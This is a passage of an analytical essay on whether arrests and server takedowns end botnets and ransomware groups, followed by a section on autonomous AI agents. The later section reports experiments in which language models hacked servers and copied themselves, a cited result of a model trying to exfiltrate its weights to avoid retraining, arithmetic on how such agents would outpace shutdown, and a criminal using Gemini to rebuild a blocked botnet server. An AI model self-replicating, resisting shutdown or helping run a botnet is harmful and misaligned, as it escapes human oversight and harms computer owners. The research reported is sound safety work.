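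Upatre's decline after the Dyre arrests was much clearer than Dorkbot's, but Dridex grew after an arrest. This comparison can't show whether arrests helped, because it covers only three operations and has no model of what would have happened without them. Police often choose targets that are large or easy to reach, so results might differ for other botnets.

### Whether the target itself ended

A market measure such as the amount of spam can be a misleading test of one operation. Bredolab has the best six-week figure of the 12 events, although other criminals were running the botnet again within days. Rustock never returned, but spam had fallen by only 14%, and that fall may not have lasted until the summer.

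The booter seizures show the same difference. Of the 48 services that police seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 had not returned by September 2023, when Vu and colleagues stopped collecting data. The follow-up lasted less than a year, but it suggests that nearly half of the seized services closed permanently, while the market recovered in six weeks. Two operators openly gave up, and one wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable. Only seven people faced arrest in the December operation, so arrests can't directly explain most of the closures, though fear of arrest might.

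*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, describes a notable gap in research on whether police action against ransomware works. Tom Meurs spent four years embedded with Dutch police cyber teams for a PhD on the subject. The interventions Meurs studied disrupted about half of the targeted groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*. The groups that continued usually attacked fewer and less prominent victims. The share of groups disrupted comes closer to measuring whether operations ended, but a disrupted group can still return within a year, as LockBit did.

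Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because researchers choose which markets to disrupt and compare them with markets they leave alone. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) describes an online experiment that tested attacks on sellers' ratings and on the delivery of goods. Partly disrupting delivery made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. This is consistent with what happened to booters that reopened but lost most of their visitors, since customers have little use for a service that works only some of the time. But an experimental market cannot show how long a real operator with servers abroad and no other occupation would keep trying.

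## How often arrests went with lasting success

The simplest test of arrests is to count how often a botnet or gang stayed inactive after police caught the person running it. Two datasets come close to providing that count, but neither follows botnets for a full year after an arrest.

### What the existing datasets count

*Tracking the Fight Against Cybercrime*, by Selck-Paulsson and Hamila, collects 418 law enforcement actions that authorities announced between 2021 and mid-2025. Arrests were the most common kind, at 29%, followed by takedowns and formal charges. But the dataset doesn't record whether the criminals later resumed their crimes.

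Meurs and colleagues found 29 interventions against ransomware groups between 2020 and March 2024, and checked whether each group kept naming victims on its leak site afterwards. In 12 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names.

Their results can be regrouped by whether the intervention included an arrest. Seven of the 17 did, and four of the seven groups targeted stopped (57%). Of the ten groups targeted without an arrest, three stopped (30%).

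That gap depends on some generous coding. Meurs and colleagues count the arrest of anyone connected with a group, even a money mule. They also count the end of the Egregor group twice, once as a success for arrests and once as a success for takedowns, because police arrested its affiliates on February 10, 2021, and took down its site six days later. Another of the three successes without an arrest followed a sanction, but according to their own list of dates, all five sanctions came after the group's last victim.

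The follow-up was also short for some groups. The data end 13 days after the police announced Operation Cronos against LockBit and less than five months after the arrest in the Ragnar Locker case. A group could therefore count as stopped in the data and still fail the twelve-month test.

### A count of 24 takedowns

The table below applies the same rule to 24 takedowns from 2008 to 2025 and lists four from 2026 that are too recent to judge. A principal operator is an alleged developer, administrator or leader, so arrests of affiliates, customers and launderers don't count. An operator is "in custody" if police arrested them within 90 days before or after the main action and they are not known to have got away during that time. "Charged, free" means prosecutors had charged a principal operator by then but police were not holding that person.

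An operation counts as "returned" if criminals were running it again within twelve months, at any size, even if they were not the original operators. It counts as "disputed" if related malware appeared within that time but it is unclear whether it was the same operation.

| Operation | Principal operator | Servers taken | Returned within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnets hosted at McColo (2008) | Neither | No, disconnected | Yes |
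| Mariposa (2010) | In custody | No, domains | No |
| Bredolab (2010) | In custody | Yes | Yes |
| Rustock (2011) | Neither | Yes | No |
| Coreflood (2011) | Neither | Yes | No |
| Kelihos.B (2012) | Neither | No, peers redirected | Yes |
| GameOver Zeus (2014) | Charged, free | Yes | Disputed |
| Dridex (2015) | In custody | No, sinkhole | Yes |
| Dyre (2015) | In custody | Yes | Disputed |
| Avalanche (2016) | In custody | Yes | No |
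| Kelihos (2017) | In custody | No, sinkhole | No |
| Andromeda (2017) | In custody | Yes | No |
| Mirai (2017) | Charged, free | No | Yes |
| Necurs (2020) | Neither | No, domains | No |
| TrickBot (2020) | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Emotet (2021) | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Hive (2023) | Neither | Yes | Disputed |
| Qakbot (2023) | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| ALPHV (2023) | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| LockBit (2024) | Charged, free | Yes | Yes |
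| 911 S5 (2024) | In custody | Yes | No |
| Lumma (2025) | Neither | No, domains | Yes |
| DanaBot (2025) | Charged, free | Yes | Yes |
| RapperBot (2025) | Charged, free | Yes | No |
| Kimwolf (March 2026) | In custody | Yes | Too recent |
| Aisuru (March 2026) | No arrest announced | Yes | Too recent |
| StealC (June 2026) | No arrest announced | Yes | Too recent, already back |
| Sality (August 2026) | No arrest announced | No, peers redirected | Too recent |

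StealC has already returned, but counting such a recent failure would make takedowns look worse than they are, because a failure can show up within days while a success takes a full year to confirm.

A "no" in the last column is also less certain than a "yes", because one new malware sample can prove that a botnet is back, but a small revival may go unnoticed.

### Operators in custody

Kelihos is probably the strongest single example in favor of arrests. Its alleged operator had rebuilt it after earlier takedowns, but it did not return after Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona in April 2017. The FBI sinkholed the botnet at the same time, though earlier sinkholes had not stopped him.

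The 911 S5 case is similar. The service sold access to home computers, many of them infected through free VPN programs, so customers could hide behind other people's internet addresses. Its administrator, YunHe Wang, closed it in 2022 and later reopened it as CloudRouter. In May 2024 police arrested Wang in Singapore, and the authorities seized the servers and domains. Nobody is known to have revived the service since.

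### Charged but free

The people who created Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and routers, published its code in autumn 2016, more than a year before they pleaded guilty in American courts. By then other criminals were running their own versions and no arrest could undo the release, so catching the creators came too late to matter much. Mirai's creators received probation and helped the FBI with other cases.

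RapperBot was built partly from Mirai's code. In August 2025 prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. They summoned him but did not detain him. Paubox, an email security company, reported that the authorities had seen no activity from the botnet since they seized it.

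In May 2025 US prosecutors charged 16 people over DanaBot, which stole passwords and installed other malware, and the authorities seized its servers. But the main suspects were in Russia. DanaBot had resurfaced by that November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

Foltz and the DanaBot suspects are in the same category in the table, but Foltz, in Oregon, could expect to go to jail if he restarted a botnet while awaiting trial, whereas the suspects in Siberia could carry on much as before, provided they didn't travel. The threat of custody may therefore have some of the effect that supporters attribute to custody itself, but only where the police can carry it out.

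### Neither arrested nor charged

Necurs, a spam botnet that had infected about nine million computers, ended without an arrest. In March 2020 Microsoft predicted the more than six million domain names that the botnet's malware would generate over the next 25 months and had registries block them. But Necurs had been mostly quiet for a year, so Microsoft may have shut down a botnet that its operators no longer valued.

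In August 2023 the FBI took down the Qakbot botnet by redirecting about 700,000 infected machines to its own servers and sending them a file that removed the malware. Researchers saw new versions of Qakbot that December. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice indicted the alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, accusing him and his associates of continuing their crimes after the takedown.

Lumma, a password stealer rented to other criminals, recovered even faster. In May 2025 Microsoft and the US authorities seized about 2,300 of its domains, and within weeks it was nearly as active as before. It declined that autumn, after unknown people published what they said were the identities of its core members. Of the three views, this decline best fits the one that criminals depend on trust.

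The Hive ransomware group is harder to classify. The FBI spent months inside its network, secretly giving victims decryption keys, before seizing its servers in January 2023. Hive never returned, but about nine months later a new group, Hunters International, appeared with Hive's software, which it said it had bought. Meurs and colleagues accept that these were two groups and record Hive as stopped, but they also include Hive in their list of rebranded groups. They record an arrest for Hive, although the American authorities announced none with the takedown.

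ALPHV clearly fails the test. The FBI seized its leak site in December 2023, but the gang retook it within hours. ALPHV had named 687 victims before the takedown and named another 64 by early March 2024. It then closed, apparently so that its leaders could keep an affiliate's share of a large ransom. The closure came about three months after the takedown but may have had little to do with the police.

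### Kimwolf and Aisuru

It is too soon to say whether Kimwolf and Aisuru have ended, but their case shows how hard it is to credit any one measure with ending a botnet. The authorities seized both botnets' infrastructure on March 19, 2026. That day, American prosecutors mentioned action against operators in Canada and Germany, but no arrests. Police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator, Jacob Butler, 62 days after the seizure.

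The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) reports that the number of very large attacks fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, thinks the March action was the likely cause. If so, the effect took several months to appear. Butler's arrest in late May fits the timing somewhat better, though two quarterly figures can't establish the cause. Another possible explanation is technical, as KrebsOnSecurity reports that a start-up called Synthient had helped fix the weakness that allowed Kimwolf to spread so quickly.

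The total number of attacks rose by 38% over the same period, mostly because of short, weak ones, and new botnets appeared. In early September, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) had described almost the opposite trend, with fewer but more intense attacks. So the fall in very large attacks may depend on which months or whose network is measured.

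### The two rates

Leaving out the three disputed cases and the recent ones, 21 operations remain.

| | Did not return | Returned | Lasting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal operator in custody | 5 | 2 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Principal operator not in custody | 4 | 10 | 4 of 14 (29%) |

Lasting success was about two and a half times as common when police held a principal operator. Charges alone made no visible difference. One of the four operations whose operators were charged but free stayed shut down, compared with three of the ten whose operators were neither charged nor held.

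Server seizures were less strongly associated with success than arrests were. Six of the 13 operations that lost their servers stayed down (46%), as did three of the eight that kept them (38%).

Arresting a principal operator was neither sufficient nor necessary for lasting success. Bredolab and Dridex continued after such arrests, and four of the nine lasting successes (Rustock, Coreflood, Necurs and RapperBot) came without one.

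The gap could also be luck. If arrests had no effect and the nine lasting successes were scattered at random among the 21 operations, the seven operations with arrests would include at least five of the successes about 8% of the time (in 9,360 of the 116,280 ways to choose seven operations from 21). Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, and these cases also weren't chosen at random, as researchers would want.

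The disputed cases don't change the result much. If Dyre returned and GameOver Zeus and Hive ended, the reading least favourable to arrests, the rate of lasting success is 63% with arrests and 38% without. On the most favourable reading, the rates are 75% and 25%.

A few coding decisions matter more:

- Avalanche counts as an arrest because police reportedly held its second administrator, but the alleged leader escaped.
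- Mariposa is dated from the arrests in early 2010. Dated from the first takedown in December 2009, it returned within weeks.
- Mirai's authors count as free, but the police had caught them in any ordinary sense of the word.

Someone could reasonably decide all three the other way. Lasting success would then follow three of seven arrests (43%) and five of the 14 other takedowns (36%), and the gap would almost disappear.

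### Who gets arrested, and which cases get remembered

Even a large and certain gap would not prove that the arrests caused it, because whether police can arrest an operator depends on where the operator is. Police caught the operators of Kelihos and 911 S5 in Spain and Singapore, respectively, which cooperate with American requests. The leaders of LockBit and the main DanaBot suspects stayed in Russia. Countries that hand over suspects are also more likely to hand over servers and domain names, so a botnet run from such a country may be easier to shut down with or without an arrest.

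Police could reach a principal operator in the seven arrest cases and also in RapperBot and Mirai. Six of these nine operations stayed down (67%), compared with three of the other 12 (25%). The gap is about as large as the one between operations with and without an operator in custody, so the table can't separate the effect of holding an operator from the effect of that person living or travelling where police can reach them.

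The effect of arrests also cannot be separated from that of technical measures, because in all five lasting successes with an arrest, defenders also took the botnet's servers or domains, or sinkholed it. Preparing an arrest can take years, as it did with Avalanche, and investigators who spend that long on a case also learn more about the network. Some of the apparent benefit of arrests may therefore come from better preparation.

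Comparing the two groups is also partly a comparison of the 2010s with the 2020s, because six of the seven arrest cases date from before 2018 and nine of the 14 others date from 2020 or later. By then, criminals had more money and better suppliers. Emotet and TrickBot could reinstall each other, while Coreflood's operators had no partner to reinstall their malware.

Police may also arrest people whose operations are already near their end. In Meurs and colleagues' data, on average, arrests came 399 days after a group named its first victim, and leak-site takedowns came after 197 days. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware brand lasted only 70 days in 2022, so a brand more than a year old that closes after an arrest might have closed that year anyway.

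Both samples overrepresent well-publicized cases. Selck-Paulsson and Hamila warn that their 418 actions include only those that became public, and so only offenders whom somebody identified or disrupted. The United States led 45% of them, which probably reflects how much it publicizes its actions as well as how many it takes. The 24 takedowns in the table are a much narrower selection of mostly famous cases, and LockBit, Emotet and TrickBot are famous partly because they survived. A small botnet that disappeared when police arrested its only operator would get little attention, as would one that a hosting company quietly shut down. Omitting the first kind makes arrests look less effective than they are, and omitting the second does the same for technical disruption, so it is hard to say which of the two the table favors overall.

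A sample like this can support the modest claim that takedowns have a better record when they combine an arrest with control of the network than when they leave the operator out of reach. Police couldn't use it to calculate the odds of success in their next case.

### Operation Endgame

Police don't always try to shut down a criminal operation permanently. Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, goes after the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a victim's network. It has returned to some of the same targets several times.

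| Round | Main targets | Servers | Arrests or warrants announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets, including Smokeloader | Over 100 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot and four others | About 300 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | One arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | None |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | None |

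The first round had the most arrests, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia, according to Fortune (2024). Police also seized a customer database from Smokeloader, a botnet whose operator, "Superstar", sold access to infected machines. They used it to find the customers, some of whom they later detained or visited at home.

In May 2025, a year after its first round, Operation Endgame targeted new malware and "successor groups" that had emerged since then, according to its website. Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* lists Qakbot and TrickBot among the targets, both of which had survived earlier takedowns. According to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), the 20 people named in the warrants had been charged, but a warrant does not mean that a suspect is in custody.

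In November 2025 the authorities took down more than 1,000 servers. On November 3, a week before the action began, Greek police had arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers. The case would meet the 90-day rule, but it is not counted because it is unclear whether VenomRAT has since returned.

The two rounds in 2026 focused on infrastructure. In June police cleaned 14,971 websites that were spreading SocGholish through fake browser updates, and restricted cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) mentions no arrests.

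Reyes (2026) reported in *Operation Endgame hits Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC* that the authorities had announced no arrests after the November 2026 round. The official accounts are consistent with this. Otto's report of Europol's announcement mentions seizures and the cleaning of 681 websites but nobody in custody. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes warrants to seize domains and remove malware. *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026), from the Dutch police (Politie), mentions investigative action aimed at Gootloader's main suspect but does not say what it involved. The police may have searched a home or questioned someone, but they do not claim an arrest.

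According to the Dutch statement, police had been watching for new StealC servers since the June takedown and had already removed 102 of them, 80 in Dutch operations. The November total of 235 servers therefore seems to include five months of work against one program.

Repeatedly removing servers forces StealC's operators to keep replacing them, and each removal interrupts somebody's thefts. Meurs and colleagues recommend this approach for ransomware, with frequent small interventions instead of a single large one, though they admit it needs better tests. Police can do this without arresting anyone, but they have to keep finding the servers for as long as someone is willing to pay for new ones.

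## The case that autonomous AI takes the lever away

Unlike StealC, an AI agent that broke into computers and ran on them would not need anyone to rent servers for it. It might also have no controller, meaning that it would keep acting, and might copy itself, with no person directing it or able to recall it. Police would then have no operator to find. Arrests, frozen accounts and attacks on trust all put pressure on people, so all three might fail at once against such an agent.

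No agent is known to have survived on its own in this way. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and escaped from their test environments, but that full escape is still hypothetical, if perhaps not far off.

The idea predates the evidence for it. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its rogue replication threat model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this model as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic had at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, but reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in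 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) argued that the threat of arrest would do little to stop an AI agent that turned to crime. He nonetheless rejected predictions of AI catastrophe and thought autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could find and exploit flaws in remote systems well enough. Experiments published in 2026 have since removed much of his reason for thinking replication unlikely.

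### A worm that ran on captured machines

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to work out how to attack each machine it found. They chose an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's involvement. The model needed a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

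Researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They gave it no directions after launch. On average it took full control of 23 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20, or about 62% of the network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

Over the 15 runs, 306 of the worm's 954 attempts (32%) produced a new copy. It still spread because other copies went back to the machines where earlier attacks had failed. Three extra machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a fixed list of flaws would therefore not have stopped it.

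The network was far easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software, so the 62% is a poor guide to what would happen in a company with ordinary defences. The worm also took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. That would give defenders more time than older worms did. But the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding.

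The experiments only partly support the claim that the worm ran on stolen computing. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, and in the main runs the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool because they had too few chips to do otherwise. They tested the theft of computing separately, on machines with real GPUs attached, and the worm set up the model and started a new copy in 69% of 32 attempts. Together the two tests make a self-sustaining worm plausible, but the main runs did not show one spreading across a network on computing power it had captured.

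Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU had to send their queries to a machine that had one, and they switched to another if it failed. If defenders had shut down every GPU machine, the remaining copies could not have planned new attacks. The GPU machines were therefore a little like a botnet's control servers, except that the worm could add more as it spread.

### Models that copied themselves

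Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told a model to break into a server and install a complete copy there, including its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the software that lets it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table gives the main results, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Attacking model | Weights it copied | Successful runs |
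|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Those of a Qwen model | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Those of a Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Those of a Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Those of a Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) |

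The Qwen models are open-weight, so they could copy their own files. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the GPT and Claude models private, so those models copied Qwen's weights instead. An agent built on a private model would first have to steal its own weights or find a substitute.

In another test, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it there, although the last copy could have continued.

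The models' ability increased quickly, with only nine months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. In earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and keep their access.

A low success rate would not necessarily stop an agent from spreading. The number of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. That takes just over three attempts at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

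The weakest part of this calculation is probably its assumption that every copy has a steady supply of suitable targets. Each of Palisade's servers had one easy, planted flaw and no defences, and stored login details that real web applications rarely expose. The researchers also gave the agent the server's address. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful GPUs, which only a small fraction of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main obstacle.

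In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly added that an agent sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would be very conspicuous. That is a good objection for an ordinary office network, but the agent would need machines in a data centre full of GPUs, where large transfers of model files are routine.

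Refusals stopped more of the largest Qwen model's runs than technical failures did. It refused the task in 77 of 124 runs against the first server and in 327 of 421 tests of the third step in the chain. A worm whose copies often refuse to attack would not spread far. But anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training, so refusals would protect people mainly from an agent that nobody had modified to carry out attacks.

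The shortage of GPU servers may not offer protection for long either. In research for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on cheap internet-connected hardware, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. One small model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of device tested. Small models could already do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests.

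Zhou and Freeman predicted in October 2026 that small models would reach that level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected such an agent to spread slowly, its copies doubling over days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. This is a projection from simplified tests, and nobody has shown the whole process on ordinary household devices. If it is right, the agent's targets could include the kind of hardware that botnet operators had already hijacked by the million.

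### What an arrest could still achieve

Arrest incapacitates a human operator because a person in custody cannot also be running attacks somewhere else. An AI agent can run as many copies, and if defenders delete one, the others keep running. If the number of copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to delete about 21% of them each day to keep the number from growing. Even after an operation that deleted 90% of the copies, the agent could recover in about ten days if enough vulnerable machines remained.

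Arresting the person who released the agent would not stop it, since by definition that person can't recall it. Police had a similar problem with Mirai after its creators published the code, but they could still look for the criminals who then ran it, whereas no person runs the copies of an autonomous agent.

For an autonomous AI, the closest equivalent to custody is control of the hardware it runs on. Police have settled procedures for arresting a suspect, but not for switching off an AI system on somebody else's computers. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI at short notice. Officials might also struggle to locate it, and backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful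 against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. An agent spread across thousands of homes would be much harder to stop this way.

An arrest can also remove a secret or a scarce skill, such as a booter manager's. An AI agent doesn't depend on a specialist in this way, because every copy with the same weights has the same abilities, and the copies may be able to pass on what they learn. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the copies shared stolen passwords and lists of the remaining machines. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that AI systems in general can combine the experience of all their copies in a way that people cannot.

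The Bredolab botnet, which was sold as a kit, outlived the arrest of its alleged operator. An agent built on an open-weight model would be like Bredolab, except that the software itself would be able to run the operation.

Sality's operator could keep the botnet's signing key off the infected machines. But if every copy of an autonomous agent needs the same key to recognise the others, defenders who capture one copy may get the key too. Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that disables one may disable them all. Rohlf suggests deliberately building such a weakness into models so that other computers could identify or limit them, but accepts that bad actors could probably remove it.

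Of the functions an arrest serves, gathering evidence would be the least affected if the attacker were an AI agent. Investigators could not offer a captured copy a shorter sentence for cooperating, but the copy may contain its instructions, a record of its attacks and the addresses of other copies. They could also run it repeatedly in a laboratory to see how it behaves. They would have to check its records against other evidence, as Guan and colleagues did when they inspected the machines directly instead of trusting their worm's logs, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code.

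This evidence could lead investigators to more copies without leading them to anyone a court could try. *Mal-Who?* (Schnader, 2019) described this problem when the technology was still far from making it real. It considers a hypothetical decentralized AI that exists only in cyberspace and acts without directions from its creator. Holding a person or a state legally responsible for an attack requires some technical evidence connecting them to it, and an AI acting by itself could make that connection unclear. It would also be uncertain which country could claim authority over the AI. The candidates include the countries where its servers are, where its data is stored and where its creators come from, if anyone can identify them.

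Schnader made four proposals:

- a compulsory register of AI systems
- a standard requiring AI systems to be explainable
- human control over any AI that the law treats as a person
- universal jurisdiction, so that any country could act against a malicious system that hides its links to people or states

The first three would mainly bind people who intend to obey the law, and someone who releases an agent to cause damage is unlikely to register it. Universal jurisdiction would settle which countries may act, but they would still need to find the copies and a defendant.

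Some human criminals hide from the police and others give up, but deterrence seems to have no counterpart for an autonomous AI. As Rohlf puts it, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." An agent that plans ahead might still respond to the threat of deletion, but probably by hiding or by copying itself sooner. Air and colleagues point to a long-standing prediction that systems trained to complete long tasks will tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't finish.

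Police could still deter people from building or releasing such an agent, but deterrence would have to work before the release, and on everyone able to do it. The more people who can run a capable open-weight model, the less likely fear of prison is to stop them all.

### Nobody to bill and nobody to frighten

Most botnets already run largely on stolen machines, but their operators still pay for the rest of the operation, such as control servers and domain names. Those payments give police a person or account to trace, and a hosting company can close the account. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, came close to running without such payments and lasted for 23 years.

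An AI agent that stole its computing power could run without anyone paying for it. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at zero. Their worm also used no commercial AI service, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account. Somebody still has to build and launch the first copy, which costs money and leaves traces, but blocking that person's bank account has no effect on a worm that is already running.

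The police operation against LockBit relied on affiliates who feared exposure and could take their skills to another gang. Copies of an AI agent do not work for a share of the ransom and have no rival gang to join. Play is a closed ransomware group with no affiliates to frighten, but its members can still fall out over money or start to suspect one another.

Low income and boredom have both driven people out of cybercrime without much help from the police. An agent would not burn out from the tedium of renewing servers and fixing broken connections. It also would not need to make a profit, so low income would not make it quit as long as it had enough computing power to keep running.

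That argument does not explain why the agent would continue. In both experiments the researchers had told the models to spread. The evidence that models would do so without being told is much weaker. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. But the researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, even though models' success rate in its tests of that ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

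Such an attack is more likely to start with a person's instruction. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts were more worried about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting on its own. A criminal who wants ransom money still has the usual reasons to keep control of the agent and still needs to get paid. The argument applies fully only if that person loses control or never wanted to keep it.

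### When payment remains a lever

An agent that rents its computing power has to earn money. Rohlf writes that it might do ordinary online work, such as writing, programming or reporting software flaws for a reward, or commit crimes, including ransomware attacks and cryptocurrency theft. A single flaw report can bring in tens of thousands of dollars. The agent could also make its funds last longer by running at lower precision, though this would make it less accurate.

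A simple budget shows how much difference the source of the computing makes. The monthly bill is

cost = rented copies × hourly price × 720 hours

Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1–2 an hour. At $1.50, one copy costs $1,080 a month and 100 copies cost $108,000. Suppose each copy earns $2 an hour. This figure is invented, and nobody knows what such an agent could earn. The 100 copies would bring in $144,000 a month, leaving a surplus of $36,000, enough to run another 33 copies.

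Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would not have to block all of this income to reverse the growth. The agent shrinks once each copy earns less than it costs, so they need to stop more than

1 − 1.50/2.00 = 25%

of the money. If they stopped half of it, each copy would bring in $1 an hour and cost $1.50. With no savings, the agent could afford only 66 copies the next month and 44 the month after. Hosting companies could speed this up by closing the accounts they found.

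Savings would let a rented agent keep running after its income was cut off. Rohlf puts the average ransom payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would pay for 100 copies for nearly four years. Even a tenth of that would last more than four months. To stop the agent quickly, the authorities would have to freeze its savings as well as its new income, and they have had trouble freezing cryptocurrency held by human criminals.

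The budget changes completely if the agent steals some or all of its computing power:

| 100 copies | All rented | 20 rented, 80 on stolen computing | All on stolen computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | $108,000 | $21,600 | $0 |
| Hourly income each copy must earn to cover the bill | $1.50 | $0.30 | $0 |
| Copies left when the money runs out | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Blocking payments would remove only a fifth of the copies in the middle column and none in the last. An agent could move from the first column to the last over time by renting computers until it had captured enough of its own. Blocking its payments would be most effective at the beginning, when the authorities might not yet know that it existed.

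Financial pressure would work better against a more capable model. The largest Qwen model needs two GPUs of a more powerful kind, which together cost $5–8 an hour to rent. At $6.50, the bill for 100 copies rises to $468,000 a month. Machines with that hardware are also harder to find and steal. An agent on cheap household devices would avoid both problems but would have to use a smaller model, which would probably be slower and make more mistakes.

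Stolen computing costs the thief nothing, but the owner still pays for the electricity and hardware, or pays the cloud company's bill if the machine is rented. A company that loses the use of a GPU worth $1,080 a month is fairly likely to investigate why its own work has slowed down, while the owner of a hijacked TV box may never notice the theft.

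## The case that people and companies remain within reach

In the best-documented attacks by AI agents so far, the law could reach somebody: a criminal who gave the AI its instructions, the company that developed it, the organisation that deployed it, or the firm whose computers it ran on. People who disagree about most other AI policy share this premise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, deployers, users and the companies that host models to secure the systems they control. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development and argues that prosecuting people who build AI systems that could go rogue and kill should be an option.

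If people and companies remain within reach, the police can pursue those behind an AI and don't need a way to arrest the AI itself. How much that achieves depends on whether those people can stop the AI and how soon they realize they should.

### One man and eight computers

In the spring of 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used Google's Gemini to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. The botnet was part of a campaign that the security company TrendAI calls "Patriot Bait". TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on about 200 logs of his sessions with the AI, covering roughly a month. Bandcampro typed what he wanted in Russian, and the AI wrote the code, set up the server and sent the commands.

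When security software began blocking the connection to the operator's control server, he told the AI to study a short migration guide, and a new server was running six minutes later. But when he returned from a break an hour and a half later, none of the infected machines had connected. The AI found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. The botnet was back two hours and 40 minutes after he had started.

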